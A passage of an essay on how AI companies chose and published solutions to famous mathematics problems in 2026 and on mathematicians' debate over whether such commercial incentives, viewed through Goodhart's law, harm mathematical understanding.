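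Test-based pay can cause both problems. A teacher who drills basic skills improves them, so the test scores are accurate, and the harm is in what the pupils did not learn. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test in 1989. Her pupils' scores no longer showed what they knew, an example of Goodhart's law. A more secure test would stop the cheating but would not restore the neglected lessons. Similarly, Lean makes it much harder to pass off a false proof as valid, but it does nothing for explanation, and may even draw more effort away from it by making solved problems easier to reward.

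*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail, all of which could affect a count of famous problems solved. The simplest, called regressional, affects any proxy with errors. The proxy equals the true goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raised them. If errors in fame vary as much as true significance does, and both follow a bell curve, a problem 4 points above average in fame will on average be only 2 points above average in significance.

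An extremal failure occurs when a proxy is used outside the conditions in which people learned to trust it. For most of history, solving a problem that had resisted everyone for 80 years usually took a new idea, so a solution was a sign of new understanding. A model may solve such a problem through persistence instead. Bloom reviewed the model's work on Erdős's distance conjecture and noted that AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering down paths that a person would have dismissed as not worth the time. A causal failure is closely related. Understanding used to produce solutions, but if a company produces them another way, the number of solutions can rise without any gain in understanding.

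In the fourth kind, adversarial failure, someone who knows the measure works to raise it. For example, a company might split one theorem into three announcements. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show how quickly such distortion can grow. Suppose a company can inflate a count by m at a cost of cm²/2, and investors pay it β for each point. It will inflate the count by β/c and collect an undeserved β²/c. If investors give the count twice as much weight, the undeserved payment quadruples.

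The damage a poor proxy does depends on the size of its worst errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the strong form is more likely when the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible. Counting solved problems would usually be an example of the weak form, but it could become an example of the strong form if Tao is right that each good problem can be used only once.

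### An invented example

Suppose a company can work on only one of two problems. Problem A has a scientific value of 3 and a publicity value of 9. Problem B has a scientific value of 8 and a publicity value of 1. If the company gives publicity a share w of the weight and science the rest, the scores are:

- A: 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w
- B: 8(1 − w) + w = 8 − 7w

The company picks A when 13w is greater than 5, that is, when publicity gets more than 5/13 of the weight, or about 38 percent. It can therefore give science more weight than publicity and still give up five points of scientific value. The same calculation would apply to a drug company that weighed sales against medical benefit when choosing trials.

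The result depends on the numbers, and a third problem could easily reverse it. A problem worth 10 on both scales, as the Riemann hypothesis might be, would score higher than A and B at every weight, so the company's motives would make no difference. The company also doesn't have to choose if it can afford to work on both A and B, as it often can at the prices OpenAI reports. The example therefore fits best when something other than money is scarce, such as the time of the staff who write up the proofs.

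The example also leaves out the chance of success. Suppose the model would solve A 60 percent of the time and B only 20 percent of the time, because A has a precise statement and is in a field where models do well. The expected scientific value of A is then 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, against 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 for B. A mathematician with no interest in publicity would also pick A. Anyone who knows only that the company worked on A cannot tell whether it chose A for publicity or because of the model's abilities.

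### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The largest study of this question covers natural scientists, most of whom were not working for AI companies. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to classify papers by whether they had used AI, based on titles and abstracts. Its classifications agreed well with expert labels and identified 310,957 papers that had used AI, or 0.75 percent of the total.

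Hao and colleagues then used another language model to place each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They repeatedly drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 percent shorter for papers that used AI than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers gathered around popular results without building much on each other's work.

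Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. This looks like the multitask problem in a university setting, because committees can easily count papers and citations but have no good way to measure exploration.

The narrowing is harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, but a cluster of AI papers narrows science as a whole only if it replaces work that would have been more varied. They acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect. The measure is also based on abstracts, and papers that all mention neural networks may count as more similar for that reason alone. This could explain part of the gap, which is less than 5 percent. The most common AI methods in the sample include support vector machines,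 which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which mainly analyse images. Both are older than large language models. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in early data on language models, but they left out mathematics and computer science.

Hao and colleagues found almost no relation between scientists' adoption of AI in an area and that area's popularity, impact or priority for funders. The availability of data mattered far more. In *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about the project, the team blames local incentives that push scientists to optimise what they already know. Scientists who chose their own topics apparently went where AI worked best, so AI could narrow research even if company managers had no say in it.

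### Does AI stay with minor questions?

In mathematics, there is strong evidence that commercial rewards do not confine AI to minor problems. djbinder writes that within a few months, AI or people who relied heavily on it solved dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of all. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples, which can settle a question without explaining much, among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21 percent). They judge at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal.

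The model's success rate also suggests that it was not limited to obscure problems. It produced results on about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, including 90 of ProofAtlas's top 500. It therefore made progress on at least 18 percent of the top-500 problems it was given (more if OpenAI did not give it all 500), compared with about 8 percent of the rest. This comparison is rough because one theorem can settle several entries in the ranking and some of the results are only partial.

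Some mathematicians also found the methods impressive. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found one of his own favourite techniques in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. Tim Santens had considered another of the results "complete science fiction". These reactions were volunteered and appeared within three days of the release, before anyone could have studied most of the papers.

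These measures cannot rule out that commercial rewards distort the research agenda. ProofAtlas's ranking favours famous problems, as publicity does, and omits questions that nobody has yet stated precisely, where a bias towards checkable problems would do the most harm. Counting solved problems also gives equal weight to a proof that opens up a field and one that nobody can use. Mathematicians sort Epoch AI's problems by significance, but this can only partly correct for that flaw because they sort them before anyone has seen a solution.

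The model's abilities may also differ from field to field. In August 2026, The Decoder reported that the mathematician Bazett thought AI did especially well in areas such as graph theory, the study of networks, but struggled in others. Models have improved greatly since then, but if some of this unevenness remains, a company could give its model a balanced list of problems and still publish a lopsided set of solutions. Comparing, by field, the 4,000 problems OpenAI attempted with the 372 it reported on would help separate the company's choices from the model's strengths.

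## How OpenAI chose and released mathematical results in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI was still testing its models on problems that outsiders had set. It ran an internal model on all ten questions in First Proof, a challenge written by leading experts in their fields. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the questions had been open for years before the experts solved them. Because the experts already had answers, they were well placed to judge the attempts. From May onwards, OpenAI announced solutions to previously unsolved problems, and it chose for itself which ones to try and which results to publish.

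### A disproof found during testing

In 1946 Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI announced in May that a model had disproved this. The company later wrote that the disproof turned up while it was evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI had chosen to test the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, so Erdős had in effect picked the topic.

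OpenAI consulted outside mathematicians once there was a proof to check. Scientific American, in a passage quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, reported that OpenAI asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to verify the argument. OpenAI also solicited a commentary from Gowers, who wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had "come close" to the same standard. The Decoder counted nine outside mathematicians who verified the proof, which people had to rewrite to make it clear. Because OpenAI chose whom to ask for commentary, Gowers's praise counts for a little less than an unprompted reaction would, though checking a proof leaves much less room for flattery.

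### Ten successes and an unknown number of failures

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. One gives new limits on how densely spheres can fit together in high dimensions. Another shows that a basic problem related to modern cryptography is hard to solve even approximately. Two of the ten settle three problems from Erdős's list (146, 180 and 183), and most of the others come from quite different fields.

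Experts cared about these problems. Yuen had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of them, and wrote of several others in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), "I feel their importance in my bones". This is good evidence that the problems mattered, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI had set out to solve, because the company called the ten it published a "selection". Willison (2026) pointed out on the day of the release that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. A month later, theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500.

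By OpenAI's figures, each solution cost about $200 in tokens, so 500 attempts at that price would have cost about $100,000. The rumour is second-hand and could be far from accurate. If it is roughly right, the ten problems reflect what Astra could solve at least as much as what anyone at OpenAI wanted solved.

Staff prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each result. OpenAI declined to list human authors, saying it would be misleading to claim authorship of an argument the model had generated. The company took responsibility for correctness and hoped mathematicians would put the results in context. It also used the release commercially, to give its next family of models the name Astra, according to a Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*.

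Readers can't learn from an authorship policy whose earlier ideas a proof depends on. In their September letter, the Fields medallists complained that AI companies often announce solutions in haste, without time to cite the relevant work of others, and that this raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. Plagiarism is research misconduct, so the charge is grave, but it concerns AI companies' announcements in general. To show that it applies to any of the ten results, someone would have to compare the paper on that result with the earlier literature.

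In early August, OpenAI hosted outside mathematicians at a daylong summit at its San Francisco offices, where Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the summit was about what would be left for human experts if AI overtook them. That is a different question from which problems the models should attempt next.

### Navier–Stokes and Tristan Buckmaster's allegations

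The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether their smooth solutions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August and announced within about two weeks that the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, the mathematician who later proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Ukrainian news report *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026), Buckmaster accused OpenAI of pressing him not to name an Anthropic co-author on the solution to a major problem. He also asked whether OpenAI had used his work in Codex to produce its own proof over a weekend of intensive computing.

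Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing power to find a solution. OpenAI denied the allegations. The company's records would probably settle the question about Codex, but outsiders have only the two sides' conflicting accounts.

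If the allegations are true, OpenAI pursued the Navier–Stokes problem, or at least hurried it, because a team that included an Anthropic employee was making progress. Competition with Anthropic would then have decided what the model worked on. If OpenAI is right, the problem may have been an obvious test for a powerful new model. Either way, it came from a list that mathematicians drew up, so hardly anyone could call it trivial, and the complaint is about credit and data.

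The alleged cost matters more for the question of who decides. A staff member can probably make a $200 attempt without asking anyone, but spending $15 million, fifteen times the prize, would presumably need approval from someone who controls a large budget. If that figure, which comes from OpenAI's accusers, is right, Navier–Stokes is the clearest case in 2026 of a manager deciding to pursue a particular theorem.

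The dispute may also make mathematicians less willing to share their work. Сизов warns that a company that sees a promising route to a discovery can now spend tens of millions of dollars to overtake the people who found it, and that this will encourage secrecy. Mathematicians may come to worry that if they discuss a problem openly, or work on it with a company's tools, the company will try to solve it first.

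In the same week as Buckmaster's accusations, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech, after researchers there had criticised the company. On 21 September it announced that it was working with the independent advisory group AGMAI. By then the new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The pace surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how to tell the field. Their surprise suggests that they were not guiding the model through each proof, though they may still have chosen the problems.

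### The 722 manuscripts of 6 October

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger. It contained 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63 percent of the 372 problems (about 234) and settle special cases of another 27 percent (about 100).

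The model attempted the roughly 4,000 problems during testing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In those cases, no mathematician steered the argument. People used their judgement mainly in choosing which problems to list and what to publish.

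At least one result, on the Riemann hypothesis, came about differently. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. One of the October papers proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that keeps narrowing as it extends.

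OpenAI states that this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it took far more than the usual three hours of computing. Someone at the company had apparently chosen the Riemann hypothesis for special effort. Together with the alleged spending on Navier–Stokes, this suggests that OpenAI used a little computing on each problem in a long list and far more on a few famous ones. Managers were probably more involved in choosing the famous problems than in compiling the list.

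The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Another 14 had needed repairs by 10 October. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. The 17 affected papers are only 2.4 percent of the 722, but hardly anyone had yet read the papers closely. Some papers also depend on others in the release. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other papers from the release, so checking it means reading all three.

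Lean does much of this work when a formal proof exists. OpenAI promised to add to the formal proofs it had published. In November the Xena Project, a blog about Lean and mathematics, said that about 45 percent of papers had checkable code.

### What the advisers and readers made of the October release

Aaronson wrote that OpenAI released the results on the recommendation of AGMAI. OpenAI said only that the group's advice and public recommendations had informed how it released them. The company put the papers on the code-sharing site GitHub, with rules for revising and citing them, and was looking for a site run by the mathematical community that would meet the group's guidelines. In both accounts, these experts advised on publication after the model had finished its work.

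Readers struggled with at least some of the papers. One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. She had to ask Astra what one step of the argument achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims all over the paper. She also thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from the paper. OpenAI said it would improve the writing and citations in future releases and fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

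These defects make it a little harder to believe that the release was meant to enable further progress in mathematics, its stated purpose. Melissa Lee, who wrote the Information Age article, suggests two other motives. OpenAI may have wanted to draw attention away from Navier–Stokes, or to strengthen the impression that it was close to artificial general intelligence before a planned stock market launch, in which it reportedly hoped to be valued at up to $1.4 trillion.

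Releasing hundreds of unreadable papers was unlikely to calm angry mathematicians. But the company would also have drawn criticism for withholding results it already had while people spent years on the same problems.

### Where the 4,000 problems came from

The origin of the list of problems would be the best evidence of who set the agenda. OpenAI said it was disclosing ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the compute used, and statistics on the number of problems attempted. It did not include how it gathered the problems in that description.

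Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that the report was too vague to pass peer review because OpenAI had referred to a "procedure" without explaining it. His claim that nobody knew the failure rate was too strong, since OpenAI had given the numbers of attempts and results. But Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so people outside OpenAI can't see how it posed the other problems to the model.

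The number of problems is indirect evidence that executives did not choose them one by one. At five minutes each, 4,000 problems would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A team of staff mathematicians could have chosen the problems themselves, or could have had an AI model collect problems from the literature and then removed the unsuitable ones.

The traceable problems come from published mathematics. Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture, and Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed another of the solved problems, about quantum computing, in 2007. The overlap with ProofAtlas's ranking and the earlier use of Erdős's problems also suggest this origin. But the traceable problems are mostly famous, and the obscure problems on the list could have a different origin.

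Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 percent, compared with about 9 percent in October. If the earlier rate refers to the 100 or so problems that OpenAI had solved by 21 September, the company had tried only about 220 by then. It may have started with a shorter, carefully chosen list and then added thousands of problems less selectively. It may also have counted successes differently.

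Most likely, mathematicians supplied the questions over several decades, OpenAI staff gathered them, and managers decided that mathematics was worth testing on and which few targets deserved a large budget. The evidence for this account is thin, and a published list with the source of each problem could easily overturn it. If it is right, managers mostly did not overrule experts about which of the 4,000 problems were worth attempting.

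Experts also lost control over the order in which questions are taken up, which is part of a research agenda. An organisation that can try 4,000 problems at once has little need to choose an order. It doesn't have to consider which problem would teach students the most, or which one a young mathematician has already spent two years on. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected to the October release, saying that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Mathematicians had published the questions, but they had not agreed that a company should answer them all in the same week.

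### Local smoothing

OpenAI handled its next major result with more care. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October. A Lean version of the proof was ready the next day, and the company published both on 26 October, as it explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Readers had a machine-checked proof from the start, whereas OpenAI had released more than half of its 6 October results without one.

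The choice of problem is easy to defend on mathematical grounds. The theorem implies two other central conjectures of analysis. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which people had settled in three dimensions only in 2025. Specialists in analysis would probably have put the theorem near the top of any list. Better handling of one theorem did not end criticism of how the company handled the rest. On 5 November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) complained that the company's lack of transparency was "still causing problems".

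### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

Anthropic sometimes gave its models a less specific task. In late July it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens. Willison quotes the prompts, in which staff told the model that the company was "not looking for low hanging fruit" and wanted hard findings. Staff decided how difficult the findings should be and apparently left the model some freedom to find the weakness itself. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, also appeared in July and was found with Anthropic's model Fable. Tao pointed out that it is extremely quick to verify, so its publication did not depend on the slow refereeing of a long proof.

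Google had also announced advances by September. Its earlier AlphaProof system worked on competition problems, so outsiders had chosen the problems and already knew the answers. AlphaProof's methods eventually appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was Anthropic's, and OpenAI's models had no known part in it. Alpöge is a domain expert, so he may well have chosen the problem himself. The choice hardly needed much deliberation, since the hypothesis is on the Clay Institute's list and was on David Hilbert's in 1900.

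Anthropic still had to supply the model and compute. It had a commercial reason to do so because OpenAI had published its partial result on 6 October, about six weeks before Alpöge's proof.

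## The dispute over whether AI companies' goals harm mathematics

Mathematicians began organising against the companies' influence before most of these results appeared. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. A smaller group spent the next eight months drafting the Leiden Declaration, which it published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people signed it that month. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists issued a shorter and more alarmed statement. The two documents make different arguments, so an effective reply to one often doesn't address the other.

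### Questions chosen because machines can handle them

The Leiden group lists five threats. AI can produce convincing but false proofs, and models can return people's ideas without citing them. Universities may come to reward the use of AI for its own sake. Companies announce results in press releases before anyone can evaluate them. Lastly, mathematics may lose its autonomy, because people will prioritize questions for their "amenability to automated mathematics" rather than because experts judge them significant.

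In this last threat, to the research agenda, mathematicians themselves do much of the choosing, and a company need never tell anyone what to study. University budgets are tight, so mathematicians accept companies' help on unequal terms. Hiring committees and funders may then start to favour problems that AI can address, and people who lack the tools, or refuse to use them, fall behind. Harris, who helped to write the Declaration, adds in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that industry publicity, which the media often repeat uncritically, spreads a distorted image of the field's purposes and priorities.

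Mathematicians have always chosen problems partly because they thought they could solve them, but now AI's strengths may determine which problems count as feasible. In August 2026, Collas wrote in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI could find counterexamples and solve stated problems, but that no system yet chose which definitions were worth making. If funding goes to the work AI does well while that remains true, work on definitions will suffer.

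The threat depends on AI being good at some kinds of mathematics and bad at others. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics. Once AI can handle every kind of question, choosing only questions it can handle no longer excludes any.

AI might also widen mathematicians' choice of questions. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, hopes that AI will free them to pursue deeper questions instead of being held up by "the first natural conjecture they cannot prove". By his account, the profession had been drifting towards narrow technical expertise for decades, independently of AI companies. So far, the Leiden group's fear has no better evidence behind it than Calegari's hope, since the Declaration gives no example of a field that has already changed course.

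The group's remedies fit the cause it identifies. It wants public computing infrastructure and research laboratories financially independent of industry, so that mathematicians who need a strong model have an alternative to the companies. It asks less of the companies, mainly that their collaborations with mathematicians meet ordinary academic standards and that employees be free to speak openly about company priorities.

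### What a solved problem used to prove

The medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. They had discussed the text for about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult more widely. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September and nearly 8,000 by 22 September.

The medallists argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights and methods. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof for years, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore a good proxy for understanding while only people could do it, but AI can now produce solutions without that understanding. They fear that if companies keep pushing for solutions as a benchmark, the stream of true-or-false answers will damage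 the conditions in which understanding grows.

The medallists call famous problems "landmarks and lighthouses" and do not say that the companies picked dull ones. They object that a community loses something when somebody solves a famous problem without exploring the mathematics around it. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole discipline, but it does not explain how answers would do damage, or why mathematicians could not simply study them.

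Bessis claimed a theorem but never wrote it up, which discouraged others from doing so. A company that publishes hundreds of hard-to-read proofs may have the same effect on a much larger scale. Nobody can get much credit for proving those theorems again, and few people get much for explaining them.

### Whether mathematicians share a goal

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, objects to the claim that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and see understanding as an important means, to those who want understanding and see problems as the means. He does not want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, and himself, that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models, usually by a few days, but has never paid him.

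He accepts that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, which says that no two positive cubes add up to another cube. He wrote down the gaps between successive cubes, then the gaps between those gaps, and so on. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He found that doing this with nth powers always ends in a constant, n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He got no closer to a proof, but he understood the topic much better when he met it again in class.

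If Gowers is right, the mathematical community has more than one goal, so the medallists cannot say that the companies' goals conflict with the community's goal. The companies could still do harm. A mathematician who most wants to solve problems herself loses more when a machine solves them first than a colleague who only wants to understand the answers. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis.

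Litt also finds no consensus among his colleagues, some of whom want to solve problems while others think of mathematics as play or poetry. His own aims are to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians. Theorems have served as the measure of success, but a computer could generate them endlessly by applying the rules of deduction to the axioms. Even a machine that selected interesting theorems and explained them beautifully would not by itself give people any understanding.

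Litt's view is close to the medallists' up to this point, but he thinks the basic issue is the technology, not the companies' behaviour, ethical or otherwise. In an earlier talk, *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he told a story in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI has become superhuman at the subject. He blames the design of academic institutions for the stall, but he expects mathematicians to avoid this outcome.

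If Litt is right, putting mathematicians in charge of OpenAI's list of problems would change little, because proofs of well-chosen theorems would also arrive without human understanding. Companies still decide how many results to publish on one day and how much work to put into each paper. But Litt estimates that existing systems can produce fairly good results for a few dollars each, so one company's restraint would not prevent a large influx of results.

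### Prizes that never excluded machines

In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) suspects that mathematicians are asking for a rule they never wrote. Mathematicians created the Millennium Prize Problems as a benchmark, and nobody excluded computers. Gans is not surprised that an industry obsessed with benchmarks went after this one. He adds that the prize money could have paid people to do the work if the work mattered more than the answer.

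Sponsors who offer a prize for an answer may want more than the answer. A school that gives a prize for the best essay wants pupils to learn to write, so a winning entry from a machine would defeat the purpose even if no rule covered machines. But the prizes are a good reply to anyone who says that companies chose the wrong problems, because mathematicians had publicly advertised those problems as the most important ones.

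Gans makes three further arguments. The Navier–Stokes problem had been around since the 1850s, so any benefit from searching for a solution should already have appeared. One person, Grigori Perelman, solved another of the prize problems in 2002, and mathematicians awarded him a Fields Medal rather than protesting. Finally, anyone who thinks the search is valuable can ignore the published solution and keep searching.

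The argument from age is weak because old problems can still produce new mathematics. In 1958, a century after the Navier–Stokes equations appeared, Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that their two-dimensional version always has a unique solution, using an inequality that became basic to the subject. Nobody knows whether the next twenty years of searching would have been as fruitful.

The comparison with Perelman leaves out the pace of new results. Mathematicians spent several years checking and expanding his terse papers, which was manageable because he had solved one problem, whereas OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems.

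The advice to ignore the solution has some merit. Gowers learned from attempting Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes as a boy, even though Leonhard Euler had settled it more than 200 years earlier. However, Gowers did not know that Euler had done so, and his career did not depend on being first. Gans concedes that people may lack the self-control to work on a problem with no prize left.

He is wrong to write that "no one complained about this" before the Navier–Stokes solution. The Leiden group had complained in June about companies using mathematics for advertising, and Collas argued in August that the companies were both setting the measure of success and selling it.

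### How much understanding mathematics needs

In a reply published by Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding but denies that understanding has a fixed form. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, followed by numerical algorithms, computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. Understanding is also selective, because mathematicians constantly rely on theorems they have not fully understood. Nguyen therefore sees verified machine proofs as another tool for mathematicians. If celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, he would consider that a discovery rather than a loss.

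He compares the situation to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific problem that satellites now solve, and nobody misses the old methods. The comparison is not quite fair to the medallists, because a sailor only wants to know where the ship is, and the engineers who run the satellites understand how they work. If no one has digested a proof, there may be nobody with that kind of understanding of it.

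Nguyen's example of a proof beyond any one person's grasp is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme for the classification in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, though other mathematicians needed about two more decades to fill one gap. Calegari, who uses the same theorem as a warning, judges it a huge success that also cooled interest in the subject. Once the famous problem was solved, most people moved to other topics, although rich questions remained, such as why the Monster, one of the most remarkable of these groups, exists at all.

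Both can be right. Mathematicians can use the classification without having absorbed its proof, and the field can still have lost people because of it. This is among the best historical evidence for the medallists' fear, but it is a single case, recalled by a number theorist who apologises to his group theorist friends for saying it. It also shows that solving a problem can lead people to leave a field even when AI played no part.

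Calegari's conclusion is hopeful. Gorenstein and two colleagues later wrote a revised, more orderly proof of the classification, and Calegari thinks the October results need similar work. He wants departments to reward such work when they hire, because, he argues, mathematicians have far more control over hiring, publishing and training than over trillion-dollar companies.

### Whether universities could reward explanation

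Cowen, an economist, had made much the same point the day after the declaration appeared. The declaration's last paragraphs say that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, finds no argument for that claim and expects more to depend on how mathematicians adapt. In his view, nothing stops them from giving status, pay and promotion to people who explain theorems that AI has proved. He also expects funding for mathematics to rise. He accepts that famous problems are the companies' current commercial priority, but thinks AI that produces and teaches understanding is likely to follow.

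Cowen is disturbed that economists may stop keeping the basic ideas of economics in their heads once a machine can supply the answers, and he admits that much of his own status depends on those ideas.

His claim that nothing stops mathematicians from rewarding explanation is doubtful in practice, even though no rule forbids it. A committee can count theorems, but Collas points out that understanding can't be counted in the same way, and that no institution has ever worked out how to pay for it directly.

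In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes that universities define a "motivated explanation" and give new and compelling ones credit similar to that for proving an open problem. Litt warns against rewarding exposition merely because AI is still bad at it, since models improve faster than universities change. If AI learns to write motivated explanations, as Cowen expects, they will stop being reliable signs that a person has understood something, as proofs did. Universities would then have to reward the teaching and discussion that explanations lead to, which are even harder to count than the explanations themselves.

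The evidence for Cowen's prediction that company priorities will broaden is mixed. Collas reports hearing from people in the field that training on published papers and online forums worked poorly, so AI companies commissioned new texts from mathematicians. Good explanations may therefore be commercially useful. But less than four weeks after Cowen called the complaints "oddly early", OpenAI released papers that Calegari describes as full of tremendous ideas and "atrociously written".

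M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, is the harshest of the critics. In Proofs and Prompts, he replies "Well, of course" to the claim that the companies' goals differ from those of mathematicians. They are giant corporations with commercial objectives, and he thinks mathematicians look naive when they complain about this, especially after Tao and others had spent years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI. Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results. But universities have long judged people by their publication lists, and he finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He calls the declaration a wasted chance to change those incentives.

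A conflict of goals can be predictable and still do harm. People downstream of a polluting factory have a complaint even if everyone expected the factory to care more about its profits than about the river. Collas makes a similar argument in economic terms, that the companies pay for the proof but don't pay the researchers who spend years reading, repairing and teaching it. Doğan's criticism of the universities is harder to answer, because the medallists have more influence over hiring and promotion than almost anyone else in mathematics, and their declaration proposes no change to either.

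In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, agrees that the companies' goals are misaligned with understanding. But he rejects the medallists' claim that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care". Berkeley kept Julia Robinson, who did fundamental work on one of Hilbert's problems, from a teaching post for 35 years. The department later lost an important National Science Foundation grant because of poor mentoring. These failures do not excuse the companies, but they make academic mathematics a weaker standard to judge them against.

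Tao had partly answered the charge of naivety a week before Doğan made it. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* quotes a comment in which Tao expressed mixed feelings about having appeared in an OpenAI promotional video. He thought the situation had got markedly worse since then, with companies racing to build powerful autonomous AI systems "regardless of their actual value to society". On this account, the companies' priorities had shifted since the video, and he had not misjudged them at the time. He has also shared other views on his blog, cross-posting Gowers's reply and publishing the guest essays by Sanderson and Calegari, who both want mathematicians to change what they reward.

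### Four complaints that run together

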